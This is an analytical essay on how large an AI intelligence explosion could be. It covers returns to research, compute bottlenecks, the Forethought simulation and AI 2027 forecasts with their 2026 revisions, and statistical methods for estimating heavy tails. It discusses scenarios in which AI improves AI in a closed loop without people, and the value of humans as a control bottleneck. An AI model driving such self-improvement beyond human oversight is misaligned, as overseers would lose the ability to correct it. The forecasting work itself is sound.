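The reactor also shows that the multiplication factor alone is a poor guide to speed. A small share of its neutrons came out late, and the reaction depended on them. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second. The reaction would have grown 1,200 times as fast with the same factor, because each generation would have been much shorter.

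### Multiplying many uncertain factors

If the total gain is a product of many independent factors, its logarithm is a sum of many independent terms. Such sums tend towards a bell curve, so the gain is roughly lognormal.

Forethought, for example, lists seven sources of efficiency beyond human learning, which multiply to between 4 and 14 OOMs. If the seven factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the total averages about 9 OOMs, with a 90% chance of being between 6.6 and 11.2. A total near 4 or 14 is very unlikely because nearly all the factors would have to fall at the same end of their ranges.

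This distribution has a thin tail when the gain is measured in OOMs. As a raw multiple, the same gain has a mean about 55 times its median, because a few very high combinations dominate the average. Multiplication alone can therefore explain why a few explosions would account for most of the expected multiple, but not why there would be a noticeable chance of 50 OOMs.

The narrow range depends on the seven factors being independent, which is doubtful because the same people guessed all of them, with the same general view of how inefficient the brain is. If the factors are all low or all high together, the 90% range widens to 4.4–13.4 OOMs. Any overlap between the factors would lower the total.

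### S-curves of very different heights

Online debates about economic history include the proposal that growth consists of many overlapping S-curves whose heights are heavy-tailed. Most new industries rise quickly and then level off, and a few very tall curves account for most of the change. If so, an intelligence explosion that followed one of the tall curves would be far larger than one that followed a typical curve.

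Suppose an explosion consists of ten S-curves, and the chance that a curve is taller than x is 1/x. The chance that the ten heights add up to more than 1,000 is about 1%, or ten times the chance that any particular curve exceeds 1,000. In nearly every such case, one curve accounts for most of the total. If the heights were thin-tailed, a very large total would usually require several tall curves.

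This proposal moves the heavy tail to the heights of the curves without explaining why those heights are so unequal. Whether the tail is heavy also depends on the scale. If the 1/x rule applies to raw multiples, each further OOM is ten times less likely, so the heights have a thin tail when measured in OOMs. The tallest of a thousand curves would typically add about 3 OOMs, and the tallest of a million about 6. Automated researchers who tried far more ideas would find taller curves, but the gain in OOMs would grow slowly.

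The evidence is mixed. The Transformer looks like one of the tall curves, but many industries have improved steadily for decades.

### What a ceiling does to the tail

Any real limit on software rules out most of the gains in the first table. Forethought models a ceiling by lowering r by a fixed amount with every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. The next table applies that rule to a ceiling 10 OOMs above the starting point, with f and p unchanged.

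| Initial r | Gain with no ceiling | Gain with a ceiling at 10 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 OOMs | 1.7 OOMs |
| 0.6 | 4.5 OOMs | 3 OOMs |
| 0.8 | 12 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs |
| 1 | Unlimited | 6 OOMs |
| 1.2 | Unlimited | 7 OOMs |
| 2 | Unlimited | 9 OOMs |

The explosion still gets bigger as r rises, but its size now changes smoothly through r = 1 and no longer has a heavy tail. Climate models behave similarly when feedback weakens as temperature rises. Roe and Armour found that this weakening would eliminate warming above about 8°C, but only if it were nearly twice as strong as published studies suggest.

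Forethought says that its rule for r could be badly wrong in either direction. If r stayed constant until software was very close to the ceiling, about 70% of explosions would reach the ceiling, given Forethought's range for r. Most of the probability would then be at a single size. In both versions, very large gains are possible only if the ceiling is very high, so the tail depends on the ceiling. Forethought's range for the ceiling stops at 16 OOMs, but Forethought says this range underestimates the upper tail because it leaves out radically new approaches to AI.

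### Compute bottlenecks

A shortage of computing power for experiments could keep explosions small even if the ceiling is far away. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse this using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. Suppose the two start out equally important, and AI increases the labour 900-fold while computing power stays fixed. Research effort then rises about 240-fold if σ is 2 and 30-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and adding more labour achieves almost nothing.

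When σ is above 1, an explosion occurs if r exceeds 1, the usual condition. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. A fixed human staff could then cause one without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Forethought assumes that σ is exactly 1, the border between the two cases.

A σ below 1 also removes the heavy tail. With a σ of 0.5 and Forethought's central values for crowding and for how quickly ideas get harder to find, even unlimited AI labour would speed up progress by only about 50%, and the pace would return to its old level after a fivefold gain (0.7 OOMs). Better AI would add labour that the company couldn't use, so no value of r would bring the explosion close to a threshold.

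To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers and the cost of computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to staff, the companies used much more of it per employee, which implied a σ of 2.6. But AI models also grew during those years, so testing an idea at close to full size took more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.1. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that adding labour doesn't help without more experiments.

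Neither estimate is very reliable. Both rest on 27 yearly observations, and calculating compute prices differently lowered the first from 2.6 to 0.9, across the border. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, nine times as much as the final training runs. If the true ratio changed over time, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

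People could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do at first. Better AI does more work per chip and takes over some of the human tasks. But the model leaves out experiments, so a lack of computing power could still prevent an explosion even if AI met all the model's conditions for one.

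The evidence is weak, so a forecaster should give serious weight to both possibilities. If there is an even chance that computing power keeps the explosion small, every probability in the 1/x tail halves. The tail exponent stays at 1, so a possible bottleneck makes huge gains less likely but doesn't make their probability fall any faster with size.

### Events with a mechanism of their own

All four explanations treat the largest explosions as bigger versions of the small ones. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argues instead that the largest events in many systems have different causes from the smaller ones. A material under stress releases energy in small cracks whose sizes follow a power law. The final break releases many times more energy than the largest of those cracks, because by then existing damage is causing further damage. Sornette calls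 such events dragon-kings. *Dragon-kings* (2012) explains that they are called kings because a king can be far richer than the distribution of wealth among his subjects would predict.

Assuming that daily losses are independent leads people to underestimate how often stock markets crash. In Sornette's example, a one-day fall of 10% happens about once in a thousand trading days. If the days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once in four million years. Markets have had many crashes of that size in recent decades, because one large loss makes the next more likely. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) reports that extreme market losses are 10 to 100 times as frequent as one would expect from the pattern of ordinary losses.

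Some of the other examples are weaker. Sornette counts Paris as a dragon-king because it is several times larger than predicted from the sizes of other French cities. But those sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of about 1, and under that law the largest city has a nearly one in five chance of being at least five times its predicted size. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) describes the evidence for dragon-kings as inconclusive in several cases, including earthquakes.

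The idea fits AI well in one respect, because an explosion would involve a new mechanism. People made all the past discoveries, and an explosion would begin when AI took over that work. We might therefore learn as little about the size of an explosion from a list of past discoveries as we would about the final break from a record of small cracks. Runchey draws a similar conclusion about fitting curves to current AI progress in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*.

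Runchey suggests looking for warning signs instead, using a model that Sornette developed for financial bubbles. In this model, growth accelerates towards a critical date, with pauses and spurts that come closer and closer together. Runchey concedes that METR's record of time horizons is too short to estimate the model's seven parameters, so nobody knows yet whether AI progress has this pattern.

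A dragon-king can still be limited in size. The final break is far larger than the cracks, but the energy stored in the material limits it. An intelligence explosion of this kind would probably either fail early or continue until it was close to a ceiling. The distribution of explosion sizes would then have two humps, which a smooth power law would describe badly.

### Variation in nature and ignorance of a number

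Earthquakes vary in size, and a long enough record shows how often each size occurs. The tail from returns near the threshold instead arises because nobody knows r, even if r has a single definite value. Roe and Baker note that the spread in their feedback factor can come from incomplete understanding, errors in observation, and real variation in the strength of the feedback.

The difference would be obvious if ten companies each had a separate intelligence explosion. If r is a property of AI research in general, all ten gains would be similar, and the first would be a good guide to the rest. If the gains came from branching chains at the threshold, each starting from one breakthrough, they would vary so much that the largest would probably exceed the other nine combined.

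| Source of the tail | Tail of the size in OOMs | Variation left if researchers knew the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Returns near the threshold | Power law with exponent 1 | None |
| Branching chains | Power law with exponent 1/2 if μ is 1, thin if μ is well below 1 | All of it |
| Many multiplied factors | Thin | None, if each factor has a fixed value |
| Unequal S-curves | As heavy as the tail of the heights | Depends on which curves researchers find |

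Of the four, returns near the threshold give the best reason to expect a heavy tail in OOMs. They require only a smooth distribution for r that includes 1, while branching requires μ to be almost exactly 1, and unequal S-curves require heights that are already heavy-tailed. But better measurement could remove this tail. If researchers established that r was 0.6 and would stay there, the expected gain would be 4.5 OOMs at the median values of f and p, and the chance of 40 OOMs would be practically zero. Measuring r that well would be hard, because each doubling takes 5% longer than the last when r is 0.8 and 1% longer when r is 0.95, yet the total gains differ by 45 OOMs.

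## What sizes do simulation models predict?

Because r is so uncertain, modellers choose a range for it and for each of the other inputs, draw values at random many times, and count how often each outcome occurs. Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought gives a 57% chance that a software intelligence explosion compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year, and an 18% chance that it compresses at least ten. These percentages reflect Davidson and Houlden's uncertainty about the inputs, so their reliability depends on the ranges chosen.

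### One doubling at a time

The simulation starts when AI can do all of a company's research. From then on, the company's computing power stays constant, nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe, and each doubling of effective compute improves AI as much as it has in recent years. Only the software improves, which gives the company more research labour but no more computing power for experiments.

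The program moves forward one doubling of software at a time and applies two rules after each:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = current r − (starting r)/N

N is the number of doublings between the starting point and the ceiling, and p, as before, measures how much research speeds up when parallel labour is added. Under the second rule, r has halved after N/2 doublings, halfway to the ceiling.

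The first doubling takes three months, the doubling time before the handover, divided by the initial speed-up from AI taking over.

### The four inputs

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

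The program draws the distance to the ceiling evenly from its range and the other three evenly on a logarithmic scale.

For the initial speed-up, Forethought compared several estimates of what would happen if 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced every researcher:

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers' estimates of the total effect | 10 |
| The same survey, adding up separate sources of speed-up | 28 |
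| Researchers' guesses about working with a tenth of the computing power | 21 |
| A list of specific gains from a superhuman coder | 5 |
| A simple economic model | 15 |

In the economic model, 900 times as much labour makes progress only 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the speed of progress by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they get in each other's way and share the same chips. Making them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by a further 30^0.5, or 5.5, because this avoids the crowding but not the shortage of chips. Forethought chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains.

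The median for r depends on a longer series of judgements. Forethought started with Epoch AI's measured figure of 1.4 for computer vision, meaning that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Forethought raised this figure to about 4, then cut it to 1.2.

The adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. Forethought also tried a version that ignores gains in intelligence and counts only how efficiently a model runs. A fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model two to four times as efficient to run, which lowers the estimate from 1.4 to about 1. Techniques such as pruning a model, storing its numbers less precisely and sending easy tasks to smaller models raise it to between 1 and 2. This shorter calculation gives a similar result, which is reassuring, but both calculations start from the same measurement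 from one field.

### A run with the median inputs

Running the program requires converting years of progress into doublings. Software doubled four times a year and accounted for half of all AI progress, so a year of overall progress equals eight software doublings, and a ceiling 11 years away is 88 doublings away. A note in the paper uses four doublings of *effective compute* a year. This is consistent with eight software doublings if each doubling of effective compute counts as about two of software, since Forethought measures software by the research labour it is worth. If the four were software doublings, even the highest ceiling would allow only eight years of progress, so an 18% chance of ten years of progress would be impossible.

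With all four inputs at their medians, the rules give:

| Time since the handover | Software doublings | r | Length of the next doubling | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days | None |
| 2.7 months | 8 | 1.09 | 9 days | 1 year |
| 5 months | 16 | 0.98 | 9 days | 2 years |
| 7.3 months | 24 | 0.87 | 10 days | 3 years |
| 10.3 months | 32 | 0.76 | 14 days | 4 years |
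| 15 months | 40 | 0.65 | 27 days | 5 years |
| 26 months | 48 | 0.55 | 79 days | 6 years |

Software makes 4.4 years of progress in the first year. It returns to its old pace after 49 doublings, nearly two and a half years in, without ever getting near the ceiling. By then the explosion has gained about six years of progress.

Most of the median explosion is a one-off gain from suddenly having far more researchers, and the feedback loop adds little. A steady eightfold speed-up in software progress would have brought four years of progress in the first year, so the loop adds about five months of progress. Software progress accelerates for the first 15 doublings, but only from 8 times its old pace to just under 11 times.

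### The input that matters most

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their medians, gives these gains in the first year:

| Input | Gain at the low end | Gain at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1 year | 11 years |
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| Distance to the ceiling | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Effect of extra parallel labour | 4.3 years | 4.6 years |

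The returns to research matter most and are the only input that can by itself push the median explosion past ten years. At an r of 3.6, software reaches the ceiling in about eight months, so raising the ceiling from 6 to 16 years of progress raises the first-year gain by almost as much. At an r of 1.2, raising the ceiling hardly changes the first-year gain.

Forethought calls the distance to the ceiling its most uncertain input, but r can still have the largest effect because the simulation varies r by a factor of nine and the distance by a factor of less than three. If the simulated range for the distance were as wide as the uncertainty about it, the distance might well matter most for the largest explosions.

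### The results and their missing tails

| Overall progress | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |
| At least 3 years, gradual version | 59% | 48% |
| At least 10 years, gradual version | 32% | 24% |

The gradual version starts with today's AI and lets automation increase until it is complete. The chance of ten years of progress nearly doubles in this version. Forethought thinks this is probably because it chose a higher median r, 1.7, and a ceiling three years further away to account for the earlier start. The result therefore isn't evidence that gradual automation causes larger explosions.

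In six out of ten runs of the main version, the ceiling is high enough to allow a gain of ten years. About 30% of those runs reach that gain within a year.

The simulation can't be used to estimate the chance of very large gains. No run has a ceiling above 16 years of progress, so the chance of gaining 20 is zero by assumption. Small explosions are also underrepresented, because no run has a ceiling below six years. Forethought warns that both tails of the distribution are too thin because the model leaves out paradigm changes, and thinks 30 years of progress in one year would probably require a radically new kind of AI.

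In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors at Forethought went further and agreed that it was "totally fair" to want a much wider range for the ceiling and more weight on really dramatic explosions. The paper's range came from people's guesses about how far AI could improve on the brain, which others then reviewed. This method is reasonable for a central estimate but gives little information about extremes. The 57% is therefore more reliable than the 18%, and neither provides a tail exponent.

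Ord points out that such models describe growth in efficient labour rather than in intelligence itself, and this applies to these results too. Forethought counts a smarter model as extra copies so that the program can use a single number, but that number measures an amount of labour. Three years of progress would improve AI as much as the last three years did only if the relationship between effective compute and ability stays the same.

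### AI 2027: a fixed size and an uncertain date

Forethought estimates the size of the gain over a fixed period, whereas *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long a fixed gain will take. The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. It assumes that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027, defined as a system that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer, cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher.

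They then guess how long people would take to reach each later milestone without AI's help and without more computing power, and how much AI at each milestone would speed up the work:

| Milestone | Median date | Time people would need to reach the next one | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 |
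| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | | 2,000 |

The human times add up to 118 years, and AI does the same work in a little over one. The human times assume that the number of researchers and the amount of hardware stay fixed while ideas get harder to find, so they represent less progress than 118 years at the recent pace, when both have been growing. At Forethought's median values, a team with fixed size and hardware would need about a century for 25 doublings of software, which is three years of progress at the recent pace. The two forecasts are therefore closer than they look. Forethought still considers *AI 2027* the more dramatic forecast, and by a rough calculation gives about a 20% chance that the explosion will be faster than the scenario's median.

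The endpoint is also less extreme than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it roughly as AI that exceeds the best human professional at every cognitive task by twice the gap between the best professional and a median one. In Forethought's example of a million-fold gain in effective compute (6 OOMs), AI researchers exceed the top expert by three times that gap. So an intelligence explosion could produce superintelligence in this sense with a gain of well under 6 OOMs, at least if skill in other fields kept up with skill in research.

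Most of the uncertainty in this forecast is about how late superintelligence could arrive. For the last step, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the time people would need runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and their interval for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They say the forecast relies substantially on intuition. They are honest to show this with an interval spanning more than five orders of magnitude, but an interval that wide leaves the median date of April 2028 with little support.

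### The 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's explosion would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

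In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead began to forecast from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They subtract one from the uplift, estimate how quickly the result doubles, and extend the trend. The starting value is very uncertain. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo settled on an uplift of 2 after weighing a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 and a survey of Anthropic staff whose answers averaged 4. After subtracting one, these estimates range from 0.04 to 3, a difference of more than six doublings.

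The largest revision followed METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR found that the company's models had gained about 29 points a year on an index of benchmark scores since October 2025, up from about 15. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives METR's estimate of the acceleration as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

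Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, based on four-fifths of a 90% speed-up, or 72%. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the quickest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

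They reached the new dates in several ways. Extending the recent rise in AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gains gives mid-2028. For their full model, they kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, which gives a median date of February 2027.

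That last result should be treated with caution because it relies only on simulated histories that were very unlikely under the original model. Three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model had been so wrong but reached no strong conclusion. If the model's structure is at fault, discarding the histories that don't match won't fix it.

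The 80% is also a guess that outsiders can't check. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and removed the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks compute for experiments is a more likely one. If so, part of the speed-up came from having more chips, and a company with a fixed number of chips couldn't count on that part.

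If METR is roughly right, its finding bears mainly on the initial speed-up. If software supplied half of earlier progress and hardware is contributing as much as before, software progress must be 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. That would exceed the bottom of Forethought's range of 2 to 32 before AI has taken over the research, so the range's lowest values look too low. The finding would hardly narrow the range for r, because one change of pace doesn't show whether later doublings will get shorter.

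Tadepalli makes the related objection that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, whereas the main dispute is whether automated research would lead to superintelligence or stall for lack of data from other fields. Mowshowitz, who also thinks some people are overreacting, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). On the available evidence, that estimate seems more sensible than treating 2027 as the most likely year, though the difference is small compared with how far everyone's forecasts have moved since the summer.

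### Forecasts of a small explosion

Under Forethought's rule, with r at 0.4, the bottom of its range, and the other inputs at their medians, progress falls back to its old pace after about one OOM of training efficiency. This matches Erdil and Barnett's limit of about one OOM of algorithmic progress. Combinations of a slightly higher r and a weak initial speed-up also produce explosions that small, but by a rough calculation they make up fewer than one run in ten.

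A shortage of computing power for experiments would make such small explosions normal, so Erdil and Barnett's forecast is hard to dismiss. The simulation has no run in which extra labour stops helping, so its percentages apply only if it keeps helping.

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, even if AI improved itself with no human help. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. If Naam's measure of strength is the same as Cunningham and colleagues' feedback factor, which reaches 1 when the loop sustains itself, the factor is now between 0.1 and 0.2. AI's help would then speed up progress by only 11% to 25%.

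That estimate appeared in September and is hard to reconcile with METR's figures. A speed-up of 1.7 times requires a factor of at least 0.4. But the conflict depends on the 80% figure. If AI caused only a fifth of Anthropic's acceleration, and new training methods or more experiments caused the rest, AI's help would amount to 18%, which is within Naam's range. Most of the evidence that would settle this is in the part of METR's report that Anthropic removed.

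Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, similarly argues that self-improvement is real and could bring a year or more of rapid progress, but that it won't lead to a fast takeoff.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan questions whether automating tasks leads to automated research at all. He was responding to an Anthropic chart that sorts the company's research tasks by level of automation and has none at the highest level yet. He predicts that even fully automating the tasks in most cognitive jobs won't cause a sudden change. He argues that once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to AI. Their own role then shifts to the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential, so they remain the bottleneck.

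Narayanan's main evidence comes from programming. A year earlier, many people expected that once AI could write nearly all the code, software output would increase enormously and programmers would become obsolete. AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams, but they ship software only moderately faster, and the benefits for users are unclear. Narayanan adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all consult the same models may end up with similar ideas.

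The programming case is good evidence against assuming that a company with 100% of its tasks automated has 900 times as much research labour. It is weaker evidence about what happens when AI can also do the work between tasks, the point at which Forethought's simulation begins. Narayanan treats that as a separate case. He thinks regulating a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, is more important than limiting computing power. He values the human bottleneck partly because it keeps people in control.

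## How could the tail be estimated when no explosion has been observed?

The simulations contain almost no information about very large explosions, and no explosion has been observed. A forecaster therefore has to rely on jumps in other technologies, gains between successive AI models, a model of the feedback loop, or expert judgement. Each of these helps estimate part of the distribution, but none gives a reliable tail exponent.

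### Fitting a tail to past jumps

One approach is to treat an explosion as another draw from the distribution that produced some set of past jumps. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a widely used method for estimating the tail of such a distribution. Most real data follow a power law only above some threshold, x_min, so the method discards everything below it. The chance that a remaining value exceeds x is then (x/x_min)^(−a), where a is the tail exponent. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the value of a that makes the observed data most probable, is:

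a = n / [ln(x₁/x_min) + ln(x₂/x_min) + … + ln(xₙ/x_min)]

Here n is the number of observations above the threshold. The standard error is about a/√n.

A popular shortcut for estimating the tail exponent is to fit a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes. Clauset and colleagues tested this on 10,000 numbers drawn from a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5. Maximum likelihood gave 1.50, but one version of the shortcut gave 0.39, with a stated error of 0.05. An exponent of 0.39 implies an infinite mean, although the mean of the true distribution is finite.

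The formula produces an exponent even if the data don't follow a power law, so the method includes two checks. The first generates thousands of artificial samples from the fitted power law and rejects the power law if no more than a tenth of them fit at least as badly as the real data. The second compares the power law's likelihood with that of alternatives such as the lognormal.

Both checks need a lot of data. With samples of about a hundred observations, the first check typically failed to reject a power law even when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential distribution. Clauset and colleagues warn that two curves can be indistinguishable over the range of the data and still predict very different probabilities for larger events.

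### What ten observations can show

Suppose a researcher has ten jumps above the threshold and estimates a tail exponent of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5/√10, or 0.47, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.4. The mean jump size is infinite at the bottom of that interval and finite at the top. The table shows how the interval narrows with more data, and the resulting range for the chance that a jump above the threshold is more than 100 times the threshold.

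| Observations | 95% interval for the exponent | Chance of exceeding 100 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 to 2.4 | 0.001% to 7% |
| 50 | 1.1 to 1.9 | 0.01% to 0.7% |
| 100 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 0.03% to 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 0.07% to 0.15% |

Excluding an exponent of 1 takes about 35 observations, and Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 for a reliable estimate. Grace found only ten large, clear jumps in 37 technological trends. This comparison understates the shortfall, because the table assumes that the power law is correct, the threshold is known and the jumps are independent.

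### Gains between AI models

AI models provide a more relevant set of gains, though not a much larger one. Epoch AI publishes scores on its capability index, the ECI, for models released since 2023. After GPT-4 in March 2023, 17 models set new records, ending with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Subtracting each record from the next gives 17 gains, which average 2.1 points.

The two largest gains came from OpenAI's early reasoning models, 6.6 points for o1-mini and 6.0 for o1, and together made up 35% of the total. The two largest of 17 draws from an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, would make up the same share on average, so this share alone doesn't indicate a heavy tail. The o1-mini gain came in twelve weeks, in which the earlier pace of 6 points a year would have added 1.4 points. This put o1-mini about ten months ahead of the earlier trend, which is a large jump for one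 release but still small compared with an explosion.

A power law also fits the larger gains, but its estimated exponent depends on the threshold. The estimate is 1.2 for a threshold of 1 point and 2.2 (95% interval 0.7 to 3.7) for a threshold of 2 points. It also depends on the starting date. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes GPT-4 as an outlier at launch. GPT-4 scored 8 to 13 points above GPT-3.5, depending on the GPT-3.5 version. Adding that single gain lowers the estimate for the 2-point threshold from 2.2 to between 1.6 and 1.8.

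The exponential distribution and the power law with the higher threshold are both compatible with the 17 observed gains, but they give very different chances of a large jump. Progress since reasoning models arrived has been 14 points a year, or 42 points over three years. The chance that one record-setting release gains 42 points is about one in 350 million under the exponential distribution and one in 1,700 under the power law.

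The gains are uncertain because the 90% intervals for the latest record-setting models are about six points wide, nearly three times the average gain. A company that releases models twice as often will also roughly halve its gain per release, even if its rate of progress stays the same.

Researchers can disagree about whether a jump occurred. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and suspects a substantial jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a milder acceleration. A jump plus a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the points quite well. If that reading is right, the list of observed jumps gains a large one that it would not have if only the slope had changed.

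More data would reduce these problems, but it wouldn't show that an explosion, in which AI does the research, belongs to the same distribution as past releases. The record of past releases is a poor guide to the tail of explosion sizes, even though it is a good guide to the next release.

### Averages that are too low, and famous cases

It might seem safer to skip the exponent and simply average the past jumps. But in a heavy-tailed distribution, much of the mean comes from cases that a small sample usually misses. For a power law with an exponent above 1, the largest fraction q of cases contributes this share of the mean:

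share = q^(1 − 1/a)

The top 1% of cases contribute 22% of the mean if a is 1.5, 46% if it is 1.2, and 66% if it is 1.1. About 90% of samples of ten observations contain no case from that top 1%, so their averages are usually too low. The averages of the remaining samples are often far too high. These errors balance over many samples when the mean is finite, but a forecaster has only one sample.

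Collecting famous cases creates the opposite error, making the tail look heavier than it is. Suppose historians are twice as likely to record a jump that is twice as large. The tail exponent of their list is then 1 lower than the true one. If the true exponent is 2, which gives a finite mean, the list will show an exponent of 1, which gives an infinite mean. A longer list chosen in the same way has the same bias.

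A single famous case can also dominate a fit. Seven of the large jumps that Grace describes range from 3 times the previous record for superconductors to 2,250 times for nuclear weapons. With the threshold set at the smallest of these jumps, the estimated exponent is about 0.6, but it rises to 1.0 if nuclear weapons are excluded. There is no reason to expect this error to cancel the tendency of small samples to miss large cases.

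### What a simulation assumes about the tail

A simulation can estimate the tail without data on past explosions by drawing inputs such as r, the returns to research, from probability distributions. It can include a mechanism that has never operated before, which a list of past jumps can't. But its upper tail depends heavily on the range assumed for the ceiling.

The table uses Forethought's rules to calculate the total gain before software progress returns to its old pace, for different ceilings and initial values of r, with the other inputs at their medians. Gains and ceilings are in years of progress at the recent pace.

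| Ceiling | Gain if r starts at 1.2 | Gain if r starts at 2 | Gain if r starts at 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| 16 years | 8 years | 13 years | 16 years |
| 40 years | 17 years | 33 years | 39 years |

When r is high, the explosion continues nearly to the ceiling, so the largest gains in the output are close to the largest ceilings in the input. Running the program more times makes the percentages more precise but adds no information about how far away the ceiling is.

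The model can also omit whatever would cause the largest explosions, as Forethought's omits new paradigms. Suppose a rival model includes them and gives the same 57% chance of at least three years of progress in one year. Beyond three years, each doubling of the amount of progress halves the chance of reaching it. The next table combines the two models, with a 10% weight on the rival.

| Progress in one year | Forethought's simulation | Rival model | Combined |
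|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 17% | 18% |
| At least 20 years | 0% | 9% | 0.9% |
| At least 30 years | 0% | 6% | 0.6% |
| At least 100 years | 0% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The models agree almost exactly on gains of up to ten years, so evidence about explosions of ordinary size would hardly help to choose between them. But the entire chance of gaining 20 years or more comes from the rival model. Doubling that model's weight doubles this chance, and refining the first model's inputs would not change it.

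The tail estimate also depends on whether the inputs are correlated. Forethought draws them independently. If a huge explosion requires both r and the ceiling to be in the top fifth of their ranges, it happens in 4% of draws when the two are independent and 20% when they always rise and fall together.

### Asking experts

Experts can consider possibilities that no model includes, but their answers depend on how the question is asked. Forethought used a survey of five researchers for the initial speed-up. Estimates built up from separate sources came to nearly three times the direct estimates of the total, which themselves ranged from 2 to 20. Both questions were about a typical value, which should be easier to judge than an extreme.

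Surveys often ask for a few quantiles, such as a median and a 90th percentile. Suppose an expert thinks an explosion has an even chance of exceeding three years of progress and a 10% chance of exceeding ten. Many distributions match both answers:

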